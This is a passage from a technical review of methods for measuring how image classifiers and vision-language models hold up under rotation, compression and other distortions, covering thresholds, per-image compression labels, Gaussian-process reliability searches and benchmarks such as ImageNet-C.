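To compare distortions, RichardWebster and colleagues calculate the area under each curve and divide it by the largest possible area, so a model that is always right scores 1. The result depends on where the test stops. If a model is right about every picture up to 20° and wrong about every picture beyond, its normalised area is 0.5 when the test ends at 40° but 0.2 when it ends at 100°. The researchers warn about this for distortions such as blur, which have no natural maximum, whereas rotation has one at 180°.

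Nicholson (2020), in *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models*, replaces the area with a threshold. The thesis studies programs that recognise the same pedestrian in different pictures, and distorts the pictures by cropping, blurring or covering them. It fits each item-response curve with a logistic function:

y = c / (1 + exp(−k × (x − x₀))) + y₀

Here x is the distortion level and y the accuracy. For a falling curve k is negative, and its size sets how steep the drop is. The threshold is the midpoint x₀, which is where accuracy has halved if it starts near c and falls to zero. With c = 0.9, k = −0.2, x₀ = 30° and y₀ = 0, accuracy is 90% at 0°, 45% at 30° and 11% at 40°. Extending the test to 100° would add only values near zero and hardly move the midpoint.

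A higher threshold means a more robust model, though one sentence in the thesis reverses this, apparently by mistake. But the threshold is relative to a model's starting accuracy, so a consistently poor model can look robust. A model that falls from 10% to 5% at 40° has twice the threshold of one that falls from 90% to 45% at 20°, although the second is far more accurate at 20°. Nicholson therefore recommends considering the threshold together with the accuracy on undistorted pictures.

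Used this way, the threshold can distinguish between models with nearly the same accuracy. On one dataset, the network AlignedReID found the right pedestrian 91.1% of the time, and a modified ResNet-50 found the right one 90.9% of the time. AlignedReID's designers built it to tolerate badly aligned images, but it was less robust than the ResNet-50 when Nicholson cropped the images.

A logistic curve also falls once and stays low, whereas Abbas and Deny's curves reach their lowest point at 90° and then rise, so one logistic curve could not describe accuracy over a half turn. A tester could fit the part up to 90° and report the recovery separately. Because the curve would be fitted to pooled accuracy, its midpoint would still describe the whole set of objects and not the angle at which any single object is misclassified.

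### The smallest turn that causes an error

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, measured failures separately for each starting pose. They rendered 30 objects found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights, on a plain background. As a check on the renderings, they showed a classifier called Inception-v3 each object in 36 common views, and it got 83% right. They then varied one parameter at a time:

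1. For each object, choose 100 random poses that the network classifies correctly.
2. For each pose, draw 100 random new values of one parameter, such as yaw, and hold the others constant.
3. Record the share of new values that cause an error, and the smallest change that does.
4. Take the median over the poses of each object, and then the median over objects.

| Parameter | New values that cause an error | Smallest change that causes an error |
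|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% change in apparent area |

The 8.02° median for pitch was measured from random starting poses, many of which lay close to an angle at which the network already failed, so it does not mean that the network misclassifies an upright bus once it tips by 8°. Suppose the network recognises an object over a band 40° wide. From the middle of the band, the nearest failure is 20° away, but from a random point inside it the median distance is only 10°. PsyPhy starts from the view the model classifies best, so its curves are not directly comparable with these medians.

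Random sampling, by contrast, makes the figures slightly too large. The new angles covered the full circle, so 100 of them are 3.6° apart on average. If the network fails everywhere beyond some angle, the nearest sampled failure lies on average 3.6° past that angle, or 1.8° if failures begin equally far away in both directions. A linear search from each starting pose would find somewhat smaller changes.

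In the experiment's best-known result, all six parameters varied at once, and the classifier correctly identified the median object in only 3.09% of random poses. Some poses placed the object far from the camera, where it looked small, and most correct classifications came when it was closer. The figure therefore reflects size as well as rotation, and many of the poses would be rare on a road.

The network's typical certainty was 0.21 for wrong answers and 0.41 for right ones. Alcorn and colleagues still collected 1,350 errors per object with a certainty of at least 0.9. They then tested two other classifiers on these pictures, and AlexNet got 99.9% of them wrong and ResNet-50 99.4%. AlexNet's result is weak evidence that the networks share weaknesses, because it also got 99.67% of random poses of the same objects wrong.

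Training AlexNet on rendered poses of the 30 objects cut its error on random poses of those objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. On other objects from the same classes, error fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. So a network can learn to recognize one school bus from below without learning to recognize other school buses from that angle.

### People and models on unusual poses

Some poses would puzzle anyone, so a fair test of models has to show people the same pictures. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects both upright and turned. They asked people and models to choose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%.

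| Viewer | Accuracy on turned objects |
|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| SWAG, the best pure image classifier | 70.1% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 69.8% |
| Five pure image classifiers, average | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |

The five classifiers averaged 99.6% on the upright objects. People with unlimited time took about two seconds and did as well on turned objects as on upright ones. With only 40 milliseconds, they fell to about the level of the classifiers on the turned objects. Viewing time therefore greatly affects comparisons between people and models, and PsyPhy's 50 milliseconds put people at a disadvantage.

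The selection of pictures was biased against the networks, because almost half of the turned pictures were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had got wrong. On the rest, the five classifiers averaged 80.0%, still well below people.

Ollikka and colleagues also checked whether people under time pressure made the same mistakes as the classifiers. They compared how often two viewers were both right or both wrong, c_obs, with the agreement expected by chance, c_exp:

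κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 58% of pictures. If they match on 79%, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.5. The classifiers agreed with one another significantly more than with people. They all mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people named it correctly from its overall shape.

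The vision-language models in the table date from 2024. A later study, *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, October 2026), tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4, on pairs of pictures of a product on a turntable. GPT-5.4 was right 97.9% of the time when judging whether the product had turned, but only 53.1% of the time when judging whether the turn was small, medium or large. People scored 88.9% on the second task, and guessing would score 33.3%. When asked for the exact angle, three open models that the team examined more closely answered 0°, 90° or 180° at least 91.8% of the time, and did so even without the pictures. A tester should therefore not rely on such a model to measure the angle. The test did not ask for the object's name, so it does not show whether the models still recognise a turned object.

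Testers can also use the turntable pictures to run a yaw sweep on a real object without building a 3D model, because the pictures show each product from 72 angles, 5° apart.

Some newer networks match people at comparing shapes. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), people and *VGGT*, a network trained on several views of each scene, had to pick out the picture that showed a different object from the others. VGGT's normalised accuracy was 83.0% and people's was 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2-Large, the single-image network that VGGT uses to process each picture, scored only 28.5% on its own. Training on several views therefore seems to provide much of what training on single photographs lacks, at least for matching shapes.

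### Letting people set the required range

A classifier that fails at 40° has a serious weakness if people recognise the object at every angle, but none if people already fail at 35°. Hu and colleagues require a model to stay accurate wherever people do. To find the human limits, they showed people pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked whether each contained a car. They then grouped the pictures by degree of visual change and used a statistical test to find where human accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals.

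On their scale from 0 to 1, the limit for ImageNet pictures was 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.91 for noise, but only 0.48 for shifted colours. The limits also depend on the pictures. The limit for frost was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some missed narrowly. For example, a ResNet-50's accuracy at spotting cars fell from 99.5% to 99.1% under noise. This counts as a failure because the requirements allow no decline, though an engineer might reasonably permit a small one.

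Shen and colleagues compare whole curves instead of a single limit, using answers from 7,718 people on 14 distortions. Their main measure is

human-relative robustness = 1 − (area by which people lead the model) / (area under the human curve)

If people average 80% over the range and their lead over the model averages 10 points, the score is 0.875. Levels where the model beats people do not raise the score, so they cannot offset levels where it does worse. Every curve covers the full range of visual change, so the area no longer depends on where a tester stops. No model matched human accuracy throughout, and the gap was widest for blur. Three models beat people under the heaviest noise, above a visual change of 0.85.

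This scale of visual change doesn't cover turned objects or flat rotation, and it is also harder to measure how human accuracy changes as an object turns. Once someone has seen an object in one pose, they recognise it more easily in others, so each person can see each object at only one angle. A tester could show each angle to a different group, but testing many closely spaced angles would take many people. Pooling results from different objects would save effort, but the same turn affects them differently.

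The human limit may not be a single angle, either. Abbas and Deny's best network mistook the hammerhead for another kind of shark in poses that hid its head, and they expect people would too. Ollikka and colleagues found that in many of the poses people got wrong at a glance, the object's long axis pointed towards the viewer, as with a violin seen end-on. If the violin keeps turning, its full length comes back into view. The range of angles at which a model should get such an object right would then have a gap around the end-on view.

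## Compressed images: measuring and predicting a threshold for each image

Compressing a photograph requires only software, whereas turning an object requires a 3D model or a turntable. Researchers in video coding for machines have therefore been able to measure how much compression a model tolerates on each of a very large number of images. Their field tries to shrink image and video files that a program will analyse, such as traffic footage, as much as possible without changing the program's results.

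The distortion level in this work is usually the quantisation parameter, or QP. A video codec splits a picture into blocks, describes each block by a set of frequency components, and rounds every component to a multiple of a step size. In VVC, a recent video standard that can also compress still images, QP runs from 0 to 63 and the step size doubles every six levels:

step size ≈ 2^((QP − 4) / 6)

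Suppose a component has a value of 50. At QP 22 the step size is 8, and simple rounding changes it to 48. At QP 40 the step size is 64, and the component becomes 64. At QP 46 the step size is 128, and the component becomes zero. Files shrink as QP rises because more components round to zero.

### Two definitions of the threshold

*Just Recognizable Distortion for Machine Vision Oriented Image and Video Coding* (2021) named a model's compression threshold the just recognisable distortion (JRD). Later works define it in two ways. *Learning to Predict Object-Wise Just Recognizable Distortion for Image and Video Compression* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the smallest distortion that notably affects recognition. Zhang's thesis, *Research on Distortion Perception Modeling for Machine Vision*, defines it as the largest distortion that leaves the model's result unchanged or correct.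 *The Last Byte* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses the largest tolerated level.

If a model never classifies the image correctly again after its first failure, the two definitions give values one QP apart. Below, "threshold" means the smallest harmful level, which corresponds to the breaking point, unless a work defines it differently.

The gap widens when a model fails at one compression level but succeeds at a higher one. In an invented example, a model recognises a bus up to QP 35, fails from 36 to 38, succeeds from 39 to 41, and fails from 42 onwards. The smallest harmful level is 36, but the largest level at which the model works is 41.

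### Labelling an object

Most of these datasets concern object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object and names its class. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-task Just Recognizable Difference for Video Coding for Machines*, published in April, label each object as follows:

1. Run the model on the original image and record each object's class, certainty and position.
2. Compress the image with VVC at all 64 QPs and run the model on every version.
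3. Mark a level as passed if the class is unchanged and both the certainty and the overlap with the original position exceed 0.75.
4. Reduce the resulting row of 64 passes and failures to one threshold.

The overlap between two boxes is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If a box 100 pixels wide moves sideways by 10 pixels, the overlap is 90/110, or 0.82, and the level can still pass. If it moves by 15 pixels, the overlap is 85/115, or 0.74, and the level fails even when the model names the object correctly.

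As in Manitest and ManiFool, the comparison is with the model's own answer on the original image, not with the true label.

### What happens to recoveries

The fourth step loses information whenever a model fails and then recovers. Liu and colleagues find a single transition point with a sliding-window correction, taken from the object-wise work of 2024, that judges each level together with its neighbours. With a window of five levels and a majority vote, for example, the correction would remove an isolated failure but keep the three failures in the bus example. This smoothing makes the labels easier for a second model to learn, but when it removes an isolated failure, the label is higher than the breaking point.

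In *Firing Bits Where It Matters*, a companion to *The Last Byte*, Xie, Li and colleagues instead look for the maximum level l such that the model passes at l and fails at l + 1. For the bus, both 35 and 41 meet that condition, so the rule, read literally, gives 41 and skips the first band of failures.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Video Coding for Machines via Satisfied Machine Ratio Modeling*, keep a separate label for every compression level they test. Their dataset therefore records recoveries, where a classifier gets an image wrong at one level but right again at a stronger one, and readers can still calculate a breaking point from the labels.

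### The datasets and their faults

The 2021 dataset contains over 340,000 images for several vision tasks. The object-wise dataset has a separate threshold for each object, so a bus and a pedestrian in one photograph can have different thresholds. It contains 29,218 original images in 80 categories, and compressing each image with VVC at 64 levels produces about 1.87 million versions.

*The Last Byte* criticises the 2021 labels for covering only people, and the object-wise dataset for admitting only objects detected with a certainty of at least 0.9. It reports that this cut-off excluded about 34.8% of valid objects. In *Firing Bits Where It Matters*, the same cut-off reduced about 60,000 detections on 10,000 images to 32,000, a loss of nearly half. The share excluded evidently depends on the detector and on what counts as a valid object. The encoder treats the discarded objects as background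 and compresses them heavily. The cut-off probably also makes models look more robust, because objects detected with low certainty tend to have lower thresholds.

Xie and colleagues built their own dataset by compressing each of 10,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, at 64 levels. The detector found 40,949 objects in the photographs. The largest tolerated QP averaged 22 for small objects, 27 for medium ones and 31 for large ones.

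Liu and colleagues object that earlier datasets deal with one task at a time. They labelled 9,088 people in 4,348 COCO images for three tasks, which were drawing a box, tracing the outline, and locating body points such as joints. The average threshold was QP 43.3 for the box, 42.7 for the outline and 40.7 for body points. The thresholds can differ much more within a single image. In one, locating body points failed at QP 32, tracing the outline at 39 and drawing the box at 51.

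These averages are far above the 28 that Xie and colleagues report over all object sizes. The datasets use different objects and models, but they also use different pass rules, so a threshold from one dataset means little without its rule. *Firing Bits Where It Matters* allows certainty to fall by at most 0.05 from its original value. An object whose certainty falls from 0.99 to 0.90 fails that rule but passes the 0.75 rule, while an object that falls from 0.78 to 0.74 passes the first and fails the second. Even within the multi-task dataset, raising the cut-off for certainty and overlap from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the average detection threshold from 45.2 to 39.7.

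Thresholds also varied with an object's position in the picture. For detection, the average was 46.6 at the centre but 39.7 and 39.3 in two of the corners. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network gathering more context around central objects. Photographers also tend to put large subjects in the middle, and larger objects had higher thresholds in all three tasks, so size may explain part of the difference.

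### Predicting the threshold

Measuring a threshold this way takes 64 compressions and 64 runs of the model, which is far too slow for a working camera. Zhang, Lin and colleagues instead train a second network to judge whether an object is still detectable at a given compression level. They apply it to each level in turn and fix answers that look wrong. The average error was 4.90 or 5.92, depending on the number of classes. But the network still needs the compressed versions as input. When Xie and colleagues timed the method, it took almost two hours per image, nearly all of it spent on compression.

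Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DT-JRD*, predict the threshold from the original image alone. They use a transformer and treat the possible QPs as classes, so the network chooses a threshold much as an ordinary classifier chooses between a cat and a dog. Ordinary classification training would penalise a guess of 37 as heavily as a guess of 5 when the answer is 36. *DT-JRD* therefore spreads the correct label over neighbouring levels. If the measured threshold is J, level k gets a weight proportional to

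exp(−(k − J)² / (2σ²))

With σ = 3, as in the 2026 work, a level three steps away gets 61% of the correct level's weight, and a level nine steps away gets 1%.

DT-JRD's predictions were off by an average of 5.574 QP on a scale from 0 to 63, enough to make the codec's rounding step too large or too small by a factor of about 1.9. An encoder using these predictions still needed 29.58% fewer bits than standard VVC for the same detection accuracy when a box counted as correct at an overlap of 0.5, and 26.84% fewer at 0.75.

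The saving is a poor measure of how accurate the predicted thresholds are. The encoder applies them only inside the objects and compresses the background more heavily, so some of the saving would probably remain even if the predictions were poor. The 2026 work provides a more informative comparison, between predicted and measured thresholds. With VVC, predicted thresholds raised accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points over standard compression at the same file size. Measured thresholds raised it by 5.5 points, so prediction achieved about 70% of that gain.

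The model in that work predicts thresholds for all three tasks at once and takes each object's size and position as extra inputs. Its average error was 3.781 steps, compared with 4.052 for DT-JRD on the same data. DT-JRD's error was 5.574 on the object-wise dataset, so errors measured on different datasets cannot be used to rank the methods. More than 85% of the thresholds for each task lay between 27 and 51. As a rough baseline, if they were spread evenly over that range, guessing 39 every time would give an average error of about 6.2. The predictions contain information about individual images, but they are too imprecise to replace a sweep on an important image.

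### What the original picture reveals

*The Last Byte* predicts a map of QPs for a whole image in a single pass, which takes 0.17 seconds. Besides the image, its network receives a map of the detector's certainty about each object. Xie and colleagues retrained the network without each input to see how much it contributed:

| Input | Error, small objects | Error, medium objects | Error, large objects |
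|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 21.1 | 15.5 | 12.3 |
| Certainty map only | 7.7 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Both | 8.3 | 7.6 | 7.5 |

The certainty map was much more useful than the picture, and adding the picture helped only with medium and large objects. DT-JRD did far better from pixels alone than this network did, perhaps because it predicts one number per object rather than a whole map.

Across all detected objects, the correlation between certainty and the largest tolerated QP was 0.512, so a straight-line relationship with certainty accounts for about a quarter of the variation (0.512² ≈ 0.26). The paper also gives a correlation of 0.718, but this was calculated over blocks of the picture instead of objects and leaves out about a fifth of the images, such as those containing a single object.

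Xie and colleagues also report that their maps cut file size by more than 90% for four other detectors, while accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.1 percentage points. The comparison files were very lightly compressed, at 5.87 bits per pixel, so any method that compressed the images more would achieve much of that saving. This saving is not comparable with DT-JRD's 29.58%, which was measured at equal accuracy.

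### The satisfied machine ratio

A threshold measured on one model may not suit another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested 12 classifiers on 10,000 pictures of single objects, compressed at 20 levels from QP 32 to 51 with HEVC, the standard before VVC. At each level they recorded whether each model still gave the same answer as on the uncompressed picture. On average, two models differed on this at 3.76 of the 20 levels. The most similar pair, two sizes of the same transformer, differed at 2.65 levels, and the least similar pair at 4.30.

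If every model failed once and never recovered, the number of levels at which two models differ would equal the distance between their thresholds. A typical pair would then have thresholds almost four QP steps apart, which is about as large as the error in the best predictions. But some models do recover, which adds to the count, so the real distance may be smaller.

To describe many models together, Zhang, Wang and colleagues define the satisfied machine ratio. For a compressed image at level q, it is

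SMR(q) = (number of models that still perform acceptably at q) / (number of models)

A classifier counts as satisfied if its top prediction on the compressed image was among its top K predictions on the original, with K set to 1, 3 or 5. A detector counts as satisfied if its boxes and classes on the compressed image are close enough to those on the original. If 54 of 72 classifiers are satisfied at QP 40, the ratio is 0.75, and an engineer who requires 0.9 has to choose another compression level.

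The researchers calculated the ratio with 72 classifiers and 98 detectors on more than 27 million images, counting each compressed version as a separate image. Smaller groups of models give a fair estimate. For classifiers, ratios from 10 randomly chosen models differed from the full result by 0.051 on average, and ratios from 30 models by 0.025.

The ratio usually falls as compression increases, but on some images it rises noticeably from one QP to the next. Random quirks of individual models would mostly cancel out over 72 classifiers, so several models must recover at the same QP. This suggests that some recoveries come from the compressed image itself, perhaps because the codec happens to round an important detail favourably. Bisection is therefore still unsafe even with many models.

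Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict the ratio by comparing an original image with its compressed version. For classifiers with K = 1, the average error was between 0.04 and 0.06 on HEVC, VVC and another conventional codec, and between 0.10 and 0.12 on two codecs built from neural networks. The network therefore predicted well for distortions similar to the kind it had learned from, and less well for a different kind.

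### Which parts could carry over to rotation

These methods were designed for compression, so applying them to rotation is an inference. The labelling steps should transfer directly, with angles in place of QPs. Engstrom and colleagues' sweep of 31 angles already produces the same kind of pass/fail sequence for every image. The satisfied machine ratio also only needs q replaced with an angle, though a tester with labelled images should count correct answers instead of unchanged ones.

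Predicting the result from the undistorted image is also plausible, since Zhong and colleagues' DeepRobust-W sorts upright images into strong and weak. But a single threshold would describe rotation badly, because an image can be rotated in either direction and the classifier can be right at an angle between two where it fails. A network could instead predict the probability of failure at each of the 31 angles. The model's certainty on the upright image would be a reasonable extra input, although using it alone missed most of the weak images in Zhong and colleagues' test.

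Other parts of the method depend on compression. To apply their thresholds to JPEG, Liu and colleagues choose the JPEG quality that gives the same pixel error inside each object as VVC. This works because both codecs degrade the picture without moving it. Rotation can cause a large pixel error even when every detail survives, so matching pixel errors would not convert a compression threshold into a rotation angle.

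An encoder can also choose a different QP for each object, while a tilted camera rotates everything in the frame by the same angle. Predicted rotation thresholds would therefore be useful mainly as warnings. If a sensor measured a tilt beyond the threshold, the system could straighten the image or ask a person to check it.

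## Accuracy over a whole dataset: finding the failing level and what the average hides

An engineer deciding how firmly to mount a camera usually needs one limit for all the pictures it will take, not a separate limit for each. To find such limits, Nguyen and colleagues call a classifier reliable at a distortion level if its accuracy on the whole distorted dataset stays above a chosen threshold h. Their example network is 82% accurate at 20°, so it is reliable at that angle if h is 80% but not if h is 95%.

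For rotation alone, testing increasing angles would find the limit. But each level c combines six distortions, including rotation, size and brightness, so it is a list of six numbers. Testing one level means distorting every image in the dataset and running the classifier on all of them, and a grid with ten values per distortion would require a million such tests.

### Predicting accuracy between tests

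To save tests, Nguyen and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a quantity at untested points from measurements at nearby ones. For any level c it gives an expected accuracy μ(c) and an uncertainty σ(c). Nguyen and Gupta (2024), in *Few-shot Algorithm Assurance*, calculate them as

μ(c) = kᵀ K⁻¹ f
σ²(c) = k(c, c) − kᵀ K⁻¹ k

Here f lists the accuracies measured so far, k describes how closely accuracy at c should follow accuracy at each tested level, and K does the same for every pair of tested levels. The value k(c, c) is the square of the uncertainty about accuracy at c before any test.

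Suppose the only test so far gave 82% accuracy at 20°, and the model uses a correlation of 0.9 between accuracy at 20° and at 25°, but only 0.1 between 20° and 45°. The expected accuracy at 25° is then 74%, and the uncertainty there falls to 44% of its starting value. At 45° the expected accuracy is 8%, but the uncertainty barely falls. The 8% is not a real forecast, because this formula gives estimates close to zero wherever it lacks data.

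The search by Nguyen and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy at a few random levels.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to the results.
3. Choose the level with the highest q(c) = β × σ(c) + (μ(c) − h), where β sets the weight of uncertainty.
4. Measure the accuracy there, label the level reliable or unreliable, and fit the process again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.
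6. Train a second classifier on the labelled levels to predict whether any other level is reliable.

With 600 trials on CIFAR-10, the search found 130 reliable levels, while random sampling found 27. Only 212 (5%) of the 4,096 levels in the grid that Nguyen and colleagues used for testing were reliable. A second classifier trained on so few positive examples might learn to predict "unreliable" every time. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add artificial examples with SMOTE, which creates new points between neighbouring examples of the rare class. They also try five kinds of second classifier.

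Labeling every level "unreliable" would be correct for 95% of the grid but give an F1 of zero, so F1 is a better measure here than accuracy. The method reached an F1 of 0.7562 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.7310 for random sampling with SMOTE. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.7562 would mean finding about 160 of the 212 reliable levels and wrongly approving about 52 others. An engineer would care more about the wrong approvals, which F1 does not measure separately.

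The test grid is also coarse. The paper describes five values per distortion, but the grid's 4,096 points equal 4⁶, which means four values for each of six distortions. If the four values are evenly spaced, the grid includes only rotations of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, so it cannot show how accurately the method locates a limit near 20°.

### Searching for high accuracy or for the boundary

Using nearly five times as many reliable levels raised F1 by only 0.025, which may be because of the selection rule. The threshold h is the same for every level, so subtracting it never changes which level scores highest. The rule therefore selects levels where accuracy is high or uncertain, regardless of the threshold.

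A search for the boundary between reliable and unreliable levels needs a different rule. Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms*, describe the general problem, level-set estimation, as finding all inputs at which an unknown function is at or above a threshold. One of their examples is a silicon ingot, where a manufacturer wants to know which regions are good enough for solar cells without measuring every point. A standard rule for this, known as the straddle, dates from 2005. Nguyen and Gupta use it in the form

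q(c) = 1.96 × σ(c) − |μ(c) − h|

An invented example with h = 0.85 compares the two rules, with β also set to 1.96.

| Expected accuracy | Uncertainty | Score, Nguyen and colleagues | Score, straddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The first rule tests the level at 0.95, which is almost certainly reliable. The straddle tests the one at 0.84, which could fall on either side of the threshold h. If the engineer lowers h to 0.5, the first rule still picks 0.95, while the straddle switches to 0.40. The two rules give identical scores to levels below the threshold, so they differ only in how they treat levels that look reliable. The first rule collects positive examples for the second classifier, but many of them may lie well inside the reliable region and add little information about its edge.

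The weight on uncertainty also affects which points the straddle tests. In a demonstration by Inatsu and colleagues, the straddle tested only points whose expected value was close to the threshold when the weight was 1, and spread its tests almost evenly when the weight was 10. They instead draw the weight at random at each step, and prove that the expected loss from misclassified points then shrinks towards zero. Another approach keeps a range of possible values for each point and tests the point whose range leaves its classification most ambiguous. *Robust Transfer Learning for Active Level Set Estimation* (2024) reports that this approach and the straddle often perform similarly.

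Nguyen and Gupta also don't use a second classifier. They call a level c reliable only if μ(c) − 2σ(c) is at least h, where μ(c) is the expected accuracy and σ(c) is its uncertainty. With h = 0.85, a level with an expected accuracy of 0.88 and an uncertainty of 0.02 does not qualify, because the lower limit is 0.84. They used five distortions and 400 trials, and compared their method with classifiers trained on random levels and adjusted for the shortage of positive examples.

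| Dataset | F1, straddle method | F1, best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.744 | 0.673 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.656 | 0.354 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.910 | 0.857 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.800 | 0.712 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.911 | 0.745 |

These gains come from changing both the search and the decision rule, so the table does not show how much the straddle contributes. The 0.910 on CIFAR-10 is higher than the 0.756 in the six-distortion study, but most of the difference probably comes from an easier task, since random sampling with SMOTE also scored higher, at 0.857 compared with 0.731.

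Both methods treat each measured accuracy as exact, which is reasonable with 10,000 images but not with ten. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% gets ten out of ten right about 11% of the time. When Nguyen and Gupta cut the CIFAR-10 set to 50 images, F1 fell from 0.910 to 0.813, and adding 500 generated images brought it back to 0.869. Nguyen and Gupta keep only generated images that the tested classifier recognises with a certainty above 0.8, which removes poor images but may also favour those that are easy for this classifier.

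### From breaking points to accuracy

A reliable level says how many images the classifier gets right, without identifying them. In one special case, the accuracy at each level still reveals the distribution of breaking points. If every image fails once and never recovers, the classifier is right at θ exactly when the image's breaking point lies beyond θ:

accuracy at θ = share of images with θ₊(x) > θ

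If accuracy is 90% at 10° and 70% at 20°, then 20% of the images have a breaking point above 10° and no higher than 20°. An image that fails at 12° and recovers by 20° breaks the equality, because it counts as correct at 20° although its breaking point is 12°. The general relation is

accuracy at θ = share that has not yet failed + share that has failed and recovered

In an invented example, two models classify ten images correctly at every rotation from 0° to just below 10°, and both score 50% at 10° and at 20°. Model A fails on images 1 to 5 at both angles. Model B fails on images 1 to 5 at 10° and on images 6 to 10 at 20°.

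| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 10° | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy at 20° | 50% | 50% |
| Images right at both angles | 50% | 0% |
| Images wrong at both angles | 50% | 0% |

The two models give the same result in any search that uses only dataset accuracy, but they need different treatment in practice. If a system photographs each object at both angles, model B classifies every object correctly in at least one photo, though the system still has to work out which answer is correct. Model A gets both photos wrong for about half the objects.

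High accuracy at two levels limits how large such differences can be. If a network is right on 99% of images at 0° and 82% at 20°, at most 19% can fail at one angle or the other, so between 81% and 82% are right at both. With many levels, this lower bound can fall to zero. A classifier that scores 95% at each of 20 levels may get no image right at all of them, yet it would pass any threshold below 95% at every level. Rotation tests by Engstrom and colleagues showed that real networks can have an all-levels accuracy far below their average.

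### ImageNet-C and its five strengths

The best-known benchmark for distorted photographs averages over both images and levels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet's validation images, each at five fixed strengths. For each kind of damage they add up a model's error rates E at the five strengths and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

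corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 kinds of damage. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest kinds from dominating the result, but summing errors across strengths hides how they grow as the damage gets heavier. A model with error rates of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% at the five strengths has the same sum as one with 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%, although the second is much better under light damage and much worse under heavy damage.

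A classifier can also get a low mCE by being accurate on clean pictures. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%. But when Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that the damage added, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet.

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measured how much ImageNet-C-style distortions change the picture and found that the five strengths are unevenly spaced. For some distortions, the measured effect does not rise steadily from one strength to the next. Shen and colleagues found that ImageNet-C images cover only 33% to 59% of the range of visual change, depending on the distortion. For Gaussian noise, almost no images fall in the lighter half of the range. As a result, one network trained on stylised pictures beat a related network on ImageNet-C noise but did worse over the full range.

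Shen and colleagues replace the five strengths with the area under a smoothed accuracy curve. Their smoothing assumes that accuracy never rises as distortion increases, which removes random bumps but would also remove a real recovery. Such recoveries can be large enough to show in an average. Saxena and colleagues tested nine vision-language models and found that glass blur (the effect of looking through frosted glass) lowered accuracy most at its lowest strength and least at its highest. More answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong as the blur grew stronger.

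ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, follows single images instead. It distorts each image slightly, for example by rotation, over a sequence of more than 30 frames. For most distortions, it counts how often the predicted class differs between neighbouring frames. When images changed size, ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, or almost five times in 30 steps. This measure would distinguish the two invented models, because between 10° and 20° model B's prediction changes on every image, while model A's need not change on any.

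Stability and accuracy under distortion can move in opposite directions. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values during training, improved VGG-19's mCE from 88.9% to 81.6% but made its answers less stable on ImageNet-P. The flip rate does not depend on the true label, and because it is an average, a few images whose predictions change constantly can produce the same rate as many whose predictions change once or twice.

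### Reporting the whole curve

Research on adversarial changes to pixels has a similar problem. Papers often report the share of images that are still classified correctly under every change up to one chosen size ε. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed instead plotting, for every ε, the share of images on which some change of size ε or less causes an error.

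Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, show why comparing classifiers at one point on the curve can mislead. They compared networks trained in different ways on CIFAR-10. With pixel changes of up to 1/255 of the brightness range, standard adversarial training had the lowest error of the four robust methods, 38%, while training with a provable bound on the loss had 43%. At 8/255, adversarial training had the highest error, 92%, while training with the provable bound had 73%. Testing a few more sizes reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of sizes with no size in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error at every size on the first list and the other has the lower error at every size on the second.

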